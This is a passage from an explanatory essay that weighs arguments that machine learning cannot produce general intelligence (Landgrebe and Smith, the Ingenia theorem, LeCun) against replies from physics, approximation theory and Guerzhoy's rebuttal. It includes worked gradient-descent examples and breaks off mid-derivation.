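# Replies to the claim that machine learning cannot produce general intelligence, and the evidence for each

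## What the sceptics claim and what a reply has to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of a machine to learn and do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as skilled people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic say they want to build it. They are using machine learning, in which engineers adjust a program's parameters until it fits data or earns rewards, instead of writing its rules by hand. Some researchers and philosophers hold that machine learning can never produce general intelligence. Others hold only that present methods will not do it, however much hardware companies use, or that success is a long way off.

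Defenders of machine learning usually reply in one of three ways. Some say that the brain learns by something like gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's models. Some argue that a system that behaves intelligently in every respect is intelligent. Others point to the pace of recent progress and expect the next five years or so to settle the question. These replies address different objections, so a good answer to one sceptic can fail to answer another.

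### How the machines learn

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. Gradient descent improves the weights by repeatedly changing each one a little, in the direction that most reduces a measured error.

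The smallest possible example has a single weight, $w$, and predicts $w \times x$. Let the input be $x = 1$, the correct answer 3 and the starting weight $w = 1$. The prediction is 1, so the squared error is $(1-3)^2 = 4$. Calculus gives the slope of the error $E$ as the weight changes:

$$\frac{dE}{dw} = 2(wx - 3)x = 2(1 - 3)(1) = -4$$

The minus sign means that raising $w$ lowers the error. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope, by a fraction called the step size, here 0.1:

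$$w_{\text{new}} = 1 - 0.1 \times (-4) = 1.4$$

The prediction is now 1.4 and the squared error is down to 2.56. A second step raises $w$ to 1.72. Each further step removes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the weight is about 2.79 after ten steps. Repeated correction moves the weight towards 3, although nobody wrote "multiply by three" into the program.

Large networks have billions of weights and need a slope for each one. Backpropagation supplies them: it works from the output backwards, layer by layer, and computes how much each weight contributed to the error. Training then lowers the average error over $n$ examples,

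$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $f$ is the network and $\ell$ measures how far its output for $x_i$ lies from the right answer $y_i$. A low average is only useful if it carries over to cases the network has never met. Statistical theory supports that hope when the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. It offers no such guarantee under distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it later meets. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rest much of their case against AGI on exactly this gap.

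A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives every possible next token a probability. Developers usually measure the model's error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 0.11 if it was nine tenths. The text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label it, and developers can use a large part of the public internet.

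Further training usually follows. In one kind, people compare the model's answers, and training makes answers like the ones they prefer more likely. In another, the model makes many attempts at a task whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem or a programming job. A program checks the final number or runs the code, and gradient descent makes the steps of the successful attempts more probable. The model still produces text one token at a time, but training has now adjusted its weights for success at tasks as well as for resemblance to human writing.

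Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters, data and computation with much the same method. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the past decade's dramatic progress to scaling and says there is room in principle for a few more factors of ten, although parts of the approach seem to be nearing their limits. Scaling differs from running more copies of one model. A thousand copies may get through more work, and together they may be able to run an organisation, but no single copy becomes more intelligent. The paper leaves open whether enough quantity produces a leap in quality. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) divides that question into two, asking whether extra computation will keep increasing capability and whether that kind of capability amounts to general intelligence. A sceptic can accept that bigger models will keep improving but deny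 that this improvement leads towards AGI.

### Impossible, insufficient, not soon

Landgrebe and Smith take the strongest position. In October 2026 they restated the thesis of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the complex systems that produce intelligent behaviour. They are materialists and do not appeal to a soul. They grant that language models are useful partial models, and effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully, but they deny that any program will ever reproduce all of human cognitive behaviour.

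In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the theory of computation. They claim to have proved that producing AGI through learning is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic machine could finish it. An intractable problem may well have a solution, but they claim that no general learning procedure could find it in feasible time. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) disputes the proof but does not claim to prove the opposite.

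The best-known advocate of the insufficiency claim is Yann LeCun, who helped invent the networks behind modern computer vision and left Meta to found the company AMI Labs. He wants AI to have world models, internal models of how the physical world changes and what an action would cause. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that he told a summit in India in February 2026 that training on text alone cannot reach human-level intelligence. In March, The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* repeated remarks he had made to Wired, in which he granted that LLMs are becoming really good at writing code but said that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". His view was the same in October, when he told an audience in Seoul that the next breakthrough will come from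 systems that understand and predict the physical world, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) on the Chinese portal 凤凰网. LeCun expects such systems to learn physical laws and causal relations, so he objects to only one kind of machine learning.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who often writes with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, has made a similar criticism since the time of GPT-3, an early large language model. He argues that an enormous training set at best compensates for the lack of a world model.

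The sceptics' claim depends on what "present methods" covers. LeCun's sharpest statements are about models that learn from text. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argues more broadly that deep neural networks of every current kind, including those that play games and generate images, are poor candidates for AGI. If a model that learns from video and robot experience reached general intelligence next year, Sublime would be wrong, but LeCun could fairly say he had predicted it.

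The remaining claim concerns dates. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that his median year for transformative AI is 2038. He means AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, and under which science and technology advance at least twice as fast as before. He also said he could not rule out its arrival within nine months, though he thinks that less likely. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher on AI risk, put his own median around 2075 in a 2023 essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, with a 3% to 10% chance in the first ten to fifteen years. He calls these numbers rough. His main reason is that the field seems to lack some of the ideas it needs, and that new ideas come from a small number of deep thinkers, whose number cannot be increased quickly with money.

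Benson-Tilsen's forecast of a late arrival therefore rests partly on his belief that current methods are insufficient. But he thinks there must be some way to make general intelligence, since evolution produced it.

### What would count as AGI

Published definitions of AGI differ so much that the same system can qualify under one and fail under another. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, define AGI as AI systems that achieve or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Someone who reads "wide range" generously could say that the chatbots of 2023 had come most of the way, since they could translate, summarise, answer examination questions and write working code. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a similar judgement that year, writing that ChatGPT, LLaMA and their rivals had already achieved the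 most important parts of AGI. *Position* (2026) quotes their remark as an example of a view that few researchers hold without reservation.

Sublime concluded that the same generation of models is not AGI. He defines AGI as a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, faster and better. It must also adapt to new situations, have creativity and common sense, and remember past problems and their solutions so that it does not repeat its mistakes. A chatbot whose weights stay fixed after training, and which keeps no record of a conversation once it ends, fails the memory condition however well it scores on exams.

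A third yardstick is the ability to do human work. In the questionnaire in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This sets a modest standard of skill across a wide range of work. Read literally, that range includes nursing, cooking and bricklaying, so a program with no body fails the test.

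A much stronger system could also be an AGI by a test of adaptability on the day it is switched on, but not yet by a test of what experienced professionals can do. Ord imagines an AI that starts out as something like the most brilliant graduate ever to apply for an entry-level job. It could learn any career faster than a person, but it has never run a company through a recession or handled a newspaper's angry sources. He thinks it might need between six months and twenty years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level, and he would not call it less intelligent for that.

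LeCun rejects the term, arguing that humans are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the capacity to respond adequately, without any preparation, to situations that follow no recurring pattern, so no score on a fixed test could establish it. Benson-Tilsen uses the term for something that works out how to work things out and uses the results to reshape the world, as humanity has. To refute any of these people, a reply has to show a system that meets that person's definition, so a system that met the definition of Schuett and colleagues would do little to refute Benson-Tilsen.

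### The AAAI survey

Discussions of insufficiency often cite a survey in which 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a panel report on the future of the field, and 475 people responded (AAAI, 2025). About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and 53% were in North America.

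The question's wording is broader than press coverage suggested. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the answer as one about large language models, but "current AI approaches" covers everything the field now does. The question also concerns only scaling, so a researcher who expects one more good idea to produce AGI by 2028 could honestly answer "very unlikely", as could one who thinks AGI is impossible.

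Some of the respondents' reasons appear elsewhere in the survey. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit facts and rules, would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. But respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% may describe a self-selected part of the 475 respondents. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before the models of the past year and a half existed.

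No later survey seems to have included the same question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues analysed a far larger sample of 4,260 responses, but they collected these in June and July 2024, and their paper is about risks and worries. On the prospects of scaling, it cites the AAAI figure. They are also wary of surveys in which researchers make predictions, because these treat respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain and divided they are. The same caution applies to the 76%, which measures what a group of researchers believed. How much weight that belief deserves depends on their reasons.

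### Which reply could refute which claim

If machine learning can never produce AGI, then present methods will not produce it and AGI by that route is not near. But neither of those conclusions implies that machine learning can never produce AGI. Present methods might lack an idea that someone could find within a year, or they might be sufficient but need thirty more years of chips and power stations.

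One example of general intelligence produced by machine learning would refute the impossibility claim, and so would a sound argument that such an example could exist. That argument would not refute LeCun and Marcus, whose claim is that scaling up present methods will not be enough, so a reply to them needs an example produced that way. Claims about timing are probabilistic. Ord gives even odds of general intelligence by 2038 and allows that it could arrive within nine months, so an arrival in 2029 would be well within his range and would not refute him. Evidence of rapid progress could only give him reason to move the date.

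The table supposes that each reply succeeds on its own terms.

| Reply | Impossible | Insufficient | Not soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain learns by something like gradient descent | Yes, if the brain's learning is machine learning in the sense the sceptic has in mind | Only if present methods also match what the brain starts with and what it learns from | No |
| A system that behaves intelligently in every respect is intelligent | Only against sceptics who grant the behaviour; Landgrebe and Smith deny that a program could produce it | Only against sceptics who grant the behaviour and call it mere imitation | No |
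| Progress is fast enough to settle the matter in about five years | Yes, if AGI arrives through machine learning | Only if it arrives by scaling present methods | Yes |

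## Arguments that general intelligence cannot be computed or learned, and the replies

People who argue that a machine could be generally intelligent start from either physics or a theorem about neural networks. Sceptics have answers to both arguments. They also argue that learning human behaviour from examples would take impossibly long, and that the world people live in has no fixed pattern for a machine to learn.

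### The reply from physics

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed that a simple idealised machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. Their thesis covers only calculation, but in 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. The argument for thinking machines is then that the brain is a finite physical system, so a universal computer could simulate it.

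1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics a closed system evolves under the operator $U(t) = e^{-iHt/\hbar}$, where $H$ describes the energies and interactions in the system and $\hbar$ is a constant of nature.
3. By the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computer can simulate that evolution as precisely as anyone likes.
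4. So a computer could do whatever a brain does.

The computer in this argument is a quantum computer, because Deutsch showed that ordinary Turing machines cannot strictly satisfy his principle for quantum systems. An ordinary computer can approximate such systems, but the direct method soon becomes infeasible. A full description of 300 two-state particles takes up to $2^{300}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Defenders use the argument to show that no law of nature rules out AGI, not to propose a way of building it.

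As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith accept the first step. They reply that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture, and that modern physics does not support it because physics has good models only of artificial or highly idealised settings. They are right that nobody has proved the principle, so the argument shows only that AGI is possible if the principle holds. But proving AGI impossible by denying the principle would require finding something in the brain that no computer could simulate.

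Roger Penrose argued that human thought is uncomputable, and Guerzhoy (2026) classifies his argument this way in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory*, which sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they allege. Penrose starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem: any consistent set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements of arithmetic unprovable. He argued that human mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so their minds cannot be running such a set of rules. The usual reply is that a mathematician knows only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and a machine can draw the same conclusion. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list Gödel's result among more than forty limits that bear on AI. None of these is a theorem that machines cannot match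 human intelligence, but the survey was unlikely to include one because Brcic and Yampolskiy assume that intelligent behaviour is computable.

Landgrebe and Smith grant that a computer could predict a complex system's behavior if given its equations and starting state. Their main objection is that nobody could ever supply them. For a human brain, this would mean specifying the interactions and initial quantum state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles, as well as the surroundings the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single course of events and could not predict an open environment. But the person whose brain was simulated could not predict that environment either. If a simulated nurse coped with a new epidemic as well as the real nurse did, she would be just as generally intelligent, even if neither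 had foreseen it.

In reply to the objection about the starting state, Rapaport (2023) argued in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that AGI needs functional equivalence, not a particle-by-particle copy of a brain. Functional equivalence means that the system responds as a person would across the relevant situations, whatever it is made of. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild both find that 12 times 13 is 156, and the calculator's designers did not need to know which of the child's neurons fired. The objection does look decisive against any plan to copy a brain particle by particle. But there is also no generic brain to copy, since human abilities vary widely, and an AGI would only have to come within their range.

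Rapaport also separates two meanings of "cannot": that nobody now knows how to model complex systems such as brains, and that no method could exist. The second claim needs a proof. Turing gave one for the halting problem by showing that a program able to predict whether any given program will ever stop would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith present that proof in their book as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, but Rapaport found no comparable proof there. To rule out a future revolution in mathematics, they rely on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but such a machine would break known laws of physics, and no known law forbids AGI.

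In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say that their thesis is compatible with simulability in principle, but that they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that captures complex systems as wholes, even with the help of learning algorithms. So when they call artificial general intelligence "impossible", they are predicting that people will never find a way to create it. An argument that a program for intelligence exists among all possible programs does not contradict this prediction. The prediction could be correct, but neither side has proved its case.

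### What a neural network can represent

The argument from physics covers computers in general and does not mention learning. Defenders of neural networks can also cite the universal approximation theorem, versions of which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published in 1989. It concerns a network with a single hidden layer, that is, one layer of units between input and output:

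$$g(x) = C\,\sigma(Ax + b)$$

Here $A$ and $b$ hold the numbers that feed the hidden units, $\sigma$ is the simple function each unit applies, and $C$ holds the weights from the hidden units to the output. Let $f$ be any continuous function on a closed and bounded region $K$, and let $\varepsilon$ be any error above zero. Provided that $\sigma$ is continuous and is not a polynomial, there is some number of hidden units and some choice of $A$, $b$ and $C$ for which

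$$\sup_{x \in K} \lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert < \varepsilon$$

In words, the network's output differs from the target by less than $\varepsilon$ everywhere in the region.

For example, suppose a network has to approximate $x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is then a chain of straight segments. With ten units there are ten segments, and the largest gap between the chain and the curve is 0.0025. With fifty units the gap falls to 0.0001, and adding more units can make it as small as desired.

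The same ten-unit network is inaccurate outside the region. Beyond $x = 1$ it continues its last segment, which has a slope of 1.9, so at $x = 10$ it gives 18.1 instead of 100. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies only inside the region.

Landgrebe and Smith list three restrictions on the theorem. First, it covers only bounded domains, while living things face open-ended situations that keep changing. Second, it guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Anyone can work out the weights in the example by hand, but nobody knows them for a task like writing a novel, and the theorem does not imply that gradient descent on a finite set of examples would find them. Third, it assumes a fixed function with one right output for each input, but the correct answer to a question like "Who is the prime minister?" changes over time.

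A defender can meet the last objection by adding the date to the input, or the whole conversation so far, or even everything a person has experienced. A human life is finite, so the region would still be bounded and the theorem would still apply. But each addition makes the region larger, so any realistic collection of examples covers a smaller part of it and the learning problem gets harder.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that the capacity to represent functions is not the bottleneck. If so, the dispute is about whether any feasible procedure could learn the right weights, or the right program of any other kind, from the available examples.

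### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that none could. They do not dispute the argument from physics. They grant that thinking is a form of computation and that a program for it therefore exists. They ask what it would cost to find one, and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

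The proof by van Rooij and colleagues concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. They make her task as easy as they can so that, if she fails, real engineers with messy internet data must fail too.

They call the task AI-by-Learning. Dr Ingenia receives a memory limit $K$ and a way of sampling from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and behaviours. A string of up to $n$ bits describes each situation $s$. Out of a finite set $B$ of possible behaviours, a smaller set $B_s$ contains those that a person might show in that situation. She has to find a program $A$ no longer than $K$. If $p_A$ is the probability that $A$ picks a behaviour in $B_s$ when the situation comes at random from $\mathcal{D}$, the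 program succeeds when

$$p_A - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 20 of them are human-like, guessing succeeds 2% of the time. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ only has to be non-negligible, which means at least $1/n^d$ for some fixed power $d$ once $n$ is large. In this example, a program that behaved like a person 3% of the time would pass. Dr Ingenia only has to find such a program with non-negligible probability.

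The theorem is that this task is intractable. How fast the work grows with $n$ matters a great deal. For $n = 100$, a method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need some 40,000 years to complete that many.

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The input is pairs $(x, y)$ from a hidden source, where $x$ is a string of $n$ bits and $y$ is a single bit. The task is to tell which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one of them does. Either some efficient program of size at most $k$ predicts $y$ from $x$ perfectly, or no program of that size does better than random guessing by more than $1/2^{n^c}$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $c = 0.5$ and $n = 10{,}000$, that margin is about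 $10^{-30}$.

van Rooij and colleagues argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and feed its pairs to the method, as if each $x$ were a situation and each $y$ a behaviour. With only two possible behaviours, guessing succeeds half the time.
3. Test the program that the method produces on fresh pairs. Repeat the whole procedure many times and keep the best program.
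4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. If it does not, answer that none does.

The supposed fast method for AI-by-Learning should eventually return a program that clearly beats guessing when a perfect program exists, but it cannot do so when none exists. It would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara's result rules this out, so the method cannot exist.

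van Rooij and colleagues draw large conclusions from this. Any AI that engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", they write, wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They think the same holds for single capacities such as language or perception, and that engineers cannot escape by building a mind piece by piece, because putting the pieces together would solve the intractable problem after all. Anyone who finds an AI very human-like has, in their view, not tested it critically enough.

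### Why the proof does not reach human behaviour

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto found the flaw in the second step. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, he points out that Dr Ingenia's method only has to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the proof applies it to pairs from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one that produces $y$ with a cipher designed to be unbreakable. The supposition doesn't imply that the method would work on every such source.

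The paper uses the same symbol, $\mathcal{D}$, for human behaviour when it introduces the problem and for an arbitrary source when it proves the theorem, which makes the change easy to miss. If $\mathcal{D}$ means human behaviour throughout, the contradiction never arises. If it means any source throughout, the proof can work, but it then shows only that some rules are easy to compute and infeasible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

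Guerzhoy supports this by applying the same proof to other tasks. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that networks learned to classify well in 2012. If ImageNet labels are substituted for human behaviour, the proof is otherwise unchanged, so it would equally show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. A defender could answer that the theorem is about how difficulty grows as problems get larger, and that success on photographs of one size proves little about that growth. Guerzhoy therefore gives a simpler example, in which the learner must separate images of below-average brightness from the rest. This is easy at any image size, yet the proof would imply that it is intractable too.

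van Rooij and colleagues do restrict $\mathcal{D}$ in one way. A feasible computation has to be able to produce the samples, as it presumably does in human brains. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij treats this restriction as significant, but it still admits a vast range of sources that have nothing to do with people, such as strings of nonsense that no one would ever utter. Human behaviour is highly structured by comparison. Chess players mostly make legal moves, and the scenes people look at contain edges, surfaces and objects. The existence of hard cases in a broad class does not make every member of it hard.

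To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and then show that its distribution is hard to learn. One possible argument is that people can carry out algorithms, and if they can carry out any algorithm, some of what they do might be as unlearnable as a cipher. Guerzhoy raises three objections. First, people usually need pen and paper for long algorithms, and learning becomes easier if the data include the written steps. Second, if the data leave out something essential, such as a cipher's secret key, no one could predict the result, but that failure has little to do with intelligence. Third, most of the algorithms that people carry out probably already exist as published software, which could be part of the training data.

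A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. Without one, nobody can learn anything. Suppose you have seen the labels of two objects and have to guess whether the label of a third is 0 or 1. If every assignment of labels is equally likely, half of those that fit what you have seen give the third object a 0 and half give it a 1, so every method of guessing does equally well. This is a simple case of the "no free lunch" theorems, which Brcic and Yampolskiy class as proven limits on learning. The theorems apply to brains as much as to computers. Learning succeeds when the learner's bias suits the world it is in, as the design of the networks that did well on ImageNet suited natural images. No one has proved that a bias suited to general intelligence cannot be found, although it may be that nobody ever will find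 one.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes a more sweeping objection, that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI because its results mainly concern exact rules for solving every case of a problem as the cases grow without limit. That goes too far, because van Rooij and colleagues had allowed for part of the objection by letting Dr Ingenia use chance and requiring only a very rough success. Their result would have mattered a great deal if it had been about human data.

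Guerzhoy makes a further argument that seems weaker. Proofs of intractability usually assume that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their answers can be checked quickly. Almost all computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Guerzhoy notes that physical processes on Earth did produce creatures with language. He argues that if producing them is intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. His own criticism of the Ingenia theorem suggests a third possibility, that the general problem is intractable but the particular case solved in nature was not.

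*Computational Brain & Behavior* published the Ingenia theorem in 2024 and Guerzhoy's rebuttal in 2026. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable, but his objection removes their reason for calling every existing system a decoy in advance. We therefore have to test a given system to find out whether it behaves like a person.

### The argument from non-ergodicity

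Landgrebe and Smith do not rely on the time that learning takes. They argue that the world gives a learner nothing stable to learn, and they state the argument in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic when following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

The left side is the average of the quantity $X$ over time in a single case, and the right side is its average over all cases. For dice, the two are equal. The average will be close to 3.5 whether you roll one die ten thousand times or ten thousand dice once each.

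A gamble from the physicist Ole Peters behaves differently. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. These average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so a player with equal numbers of wins and losses loses about 5% a round ($\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$).

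After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the original stake. The average is 1.1025, yet three players in four have lost money. If everyone starts with $100, average wealth after a hundred rounds is about $13,000, while the median player has about 50 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead. A few enormous fortunes account for the high average, so it is a poor guide to the typical player's result.

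Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines can never overcome distribution shift because human beings and their surroundings are complex systems, and complex systems are non-ergodic. Future situations will therefore always include some that past data did not represent. They conclude that low training error does not guarantee good performance later, and that no amount of additional data would help.

The gamble does not support a conclusion this strong. Anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can work out the two multipliers and the odds, then calculate how fast average wealth grows and the typical player's wealth declines. The process is non-ergodic in wealth but still easy to learn. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is simple, and say that it does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. Their argument then depends on that further premise, which does not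 follow from the mathematics of ergodicity.

The premise is too strong as a description of the world, which has predictable regularities such as night following day and bakeries opening in the morning. Landgrebe and Smith grant that partial models of complex systems exist, such as language models that produce mostly correct syntax. Rapaport noticed that their book describes complex systems as ones that do not allow reliable mathematical prediction, which makes the claim that nobody can model them true almost by definition. One of the textbooks it cites on the subject, by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, takes the opposite view and calls complex systems algorithmic.

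Another problem with the argument is that the lack of a guarantee doesn't imply failure. A model can do well in new circumstances even if no theorem guarantees that it will. Rapaport uses self-driving cars as an example. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith demand that these cars have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers have never been that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement.

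### Would it rule out human learning too?

People also learn from the past and then act in a future that differs from it. A doctor who trained in the 1990s had never seen a case of Covid-19 before 2020. If a changing world made learning from experience useless, her experience would have been useless too, and the argument would prove that human intelligence is also impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that their argument is about mathematical models, and that the brain does not depend on one. They say the brain can cope with non-ergodic processes without preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. They add that much of this ability is practical and unconscious, and leaves no record from which a machine could learn. In their view, a computer lacks this ability because it can only run algorithms, which always implement mathematical models.

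This answer keeps the argument from refuting itself. But if a brain can cope with a world that has no fixed distribution, then the lack of one does not prevent a physical system from being intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a separate reason why a computer could not be such a system. Their reason is the claim that nobody can obtain an adequate model of the brain, which they also used against the argument from physics, and ergodicity adds little to that claim.

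Rapaport also points out that two complex systems are involved, the brain and the world in which it acts. An agent can act well in a world that it cannot model completely. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room near 20 degrees through weather that it cannot predict. Its job is too simple to prove anything about general intelligence, but it shows that control does not always require a forecast. People also rely on partial models, and Rapaport thinks they have to, because a mind that tried to take account of everything would never act. He cites the AI researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. By that standard, people and machines both have to work with incomplete knowledge of the world.

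Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction. They expect machines to fail on sequences of tokens absent from their training data when tested with constantly renewed material that developers cannot train on. Read literally, the prediction covers almost any long and unusual request, since a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could in principle receive about $10^{94}$ different sequences of twenty tokens. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean situations that are new in some deeper way. Experiments must determine how well models handle those, and the two accept that failures on particular tests could never establish that all machines must always fail.

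### Possible in principle, by which method?

No proof that machine learning cannot reach general intelligence has survived these objections, but the objections do not show that present methods will succeed. If Deutsch's 1985 principle and the 1989 universal approximation theorem showed that, they would have shown the same about the methods of 1989, whose networks could do very little. The argument from physics also does not favour learning, because it applies equally to a program written by hand.

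Rapaport rejects the claim that machines cannot have general intelligence, but he does not believe present methods are enough to produce it. In 2023 he thought that language models lacked a real ability to remember, reason and revise their beliefs, and that AGI would need machine learning combined with explicit rules and common-sense knowledge. He compared Landgrebe and Smith to people who say that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He wrote that even the combination he favours might not be enough, but that engineers might still need it as part of a method that is, just as they might need a ladder to climb into the rocket.

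When Guerzhoy sorted the sceptics' arguments, he was surprised by how many were about learnability. In these arguments, human-level ability is computable and a network could represent it, but no network would acquire it from a feasible amount of data. He places LeCun's argument in this group. A large enough network could contain a model of the physical world, but LeCun doubts that it would learn one from text alone. No theorem settles whether he is right. The answer depends on what a learner starts with, what data it receives and how it changes in response, and the brain is the only learner known to have reached general intelligence.

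## Whether the brain learns by gradient descent

The brain is a network of neurons, cells that pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses. Learning changes the strength of synapses, much as training changes the weights of an artificial network. Defenders of machine learning argue that if the brain makes these changes by something like gradient descent, gradient descent has already produced general intelligence and could do so again in a machine.

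"Something like gradient descent" may simply mean that successful learning changes synapses in directions that reduce error, which is nearly true by definition. The stronger claim is that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, computes something close to the gradients that backpropagation computes in an artificial network. Neuroscientists have not settled whether it does.

### Why the weak claim proves little

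Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, state the weak claim as a matter of definition: if an animal has learned a task, its brain must have changed in a direction that lowers its error. For a small change $\Delta w$ in the weights, the error changes by roughly

$$\Delta E \approx \nabla E \cdot \Delta w$$

where $\nabla E$, the gradient, lists the slope of the error for every weight. The error falls whenever this product is negative, which is true for half of all possible directions. Gradient descent takes the steepest of them. A brain that altered its synapses at random and kept only the changes that helped would satisfy the weak claim too, although with trillions of synapses it would learn extremely slowly.

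The fact that people learn is not evidence that they learn the way language models do. The strong claim is about how the brain solves credit assignment, which is the problem of working out which connections to change, and how, when the whole system makes an error.

### Backpropagation with two weights

A network with two weights in a row is enough to show what backpropagation requires. The input $x$ reaches a middle unit through the weight $w_1$, and the middle unit reaches the output through $w_2$:

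$$h = w_1 x, \qquad \hat{y} = w_2 h$$

Let $x = 1$, $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 2$, and let the target be 2. The middle unit's activity $h$ is 0.5 and the output $\hat{y}$ is 1. The output is too low by 1, so the signed error is $e = \hat{y} - 2 = -1$. With half the squared error as the measure, $E = \frac{1}{2}e^2 = 0.5$. Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_2} = e\,h = (-1)(0.5) = -0.5$$

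$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_1} = e\,w_2\,x = (-1)(2)(1) = -2$$

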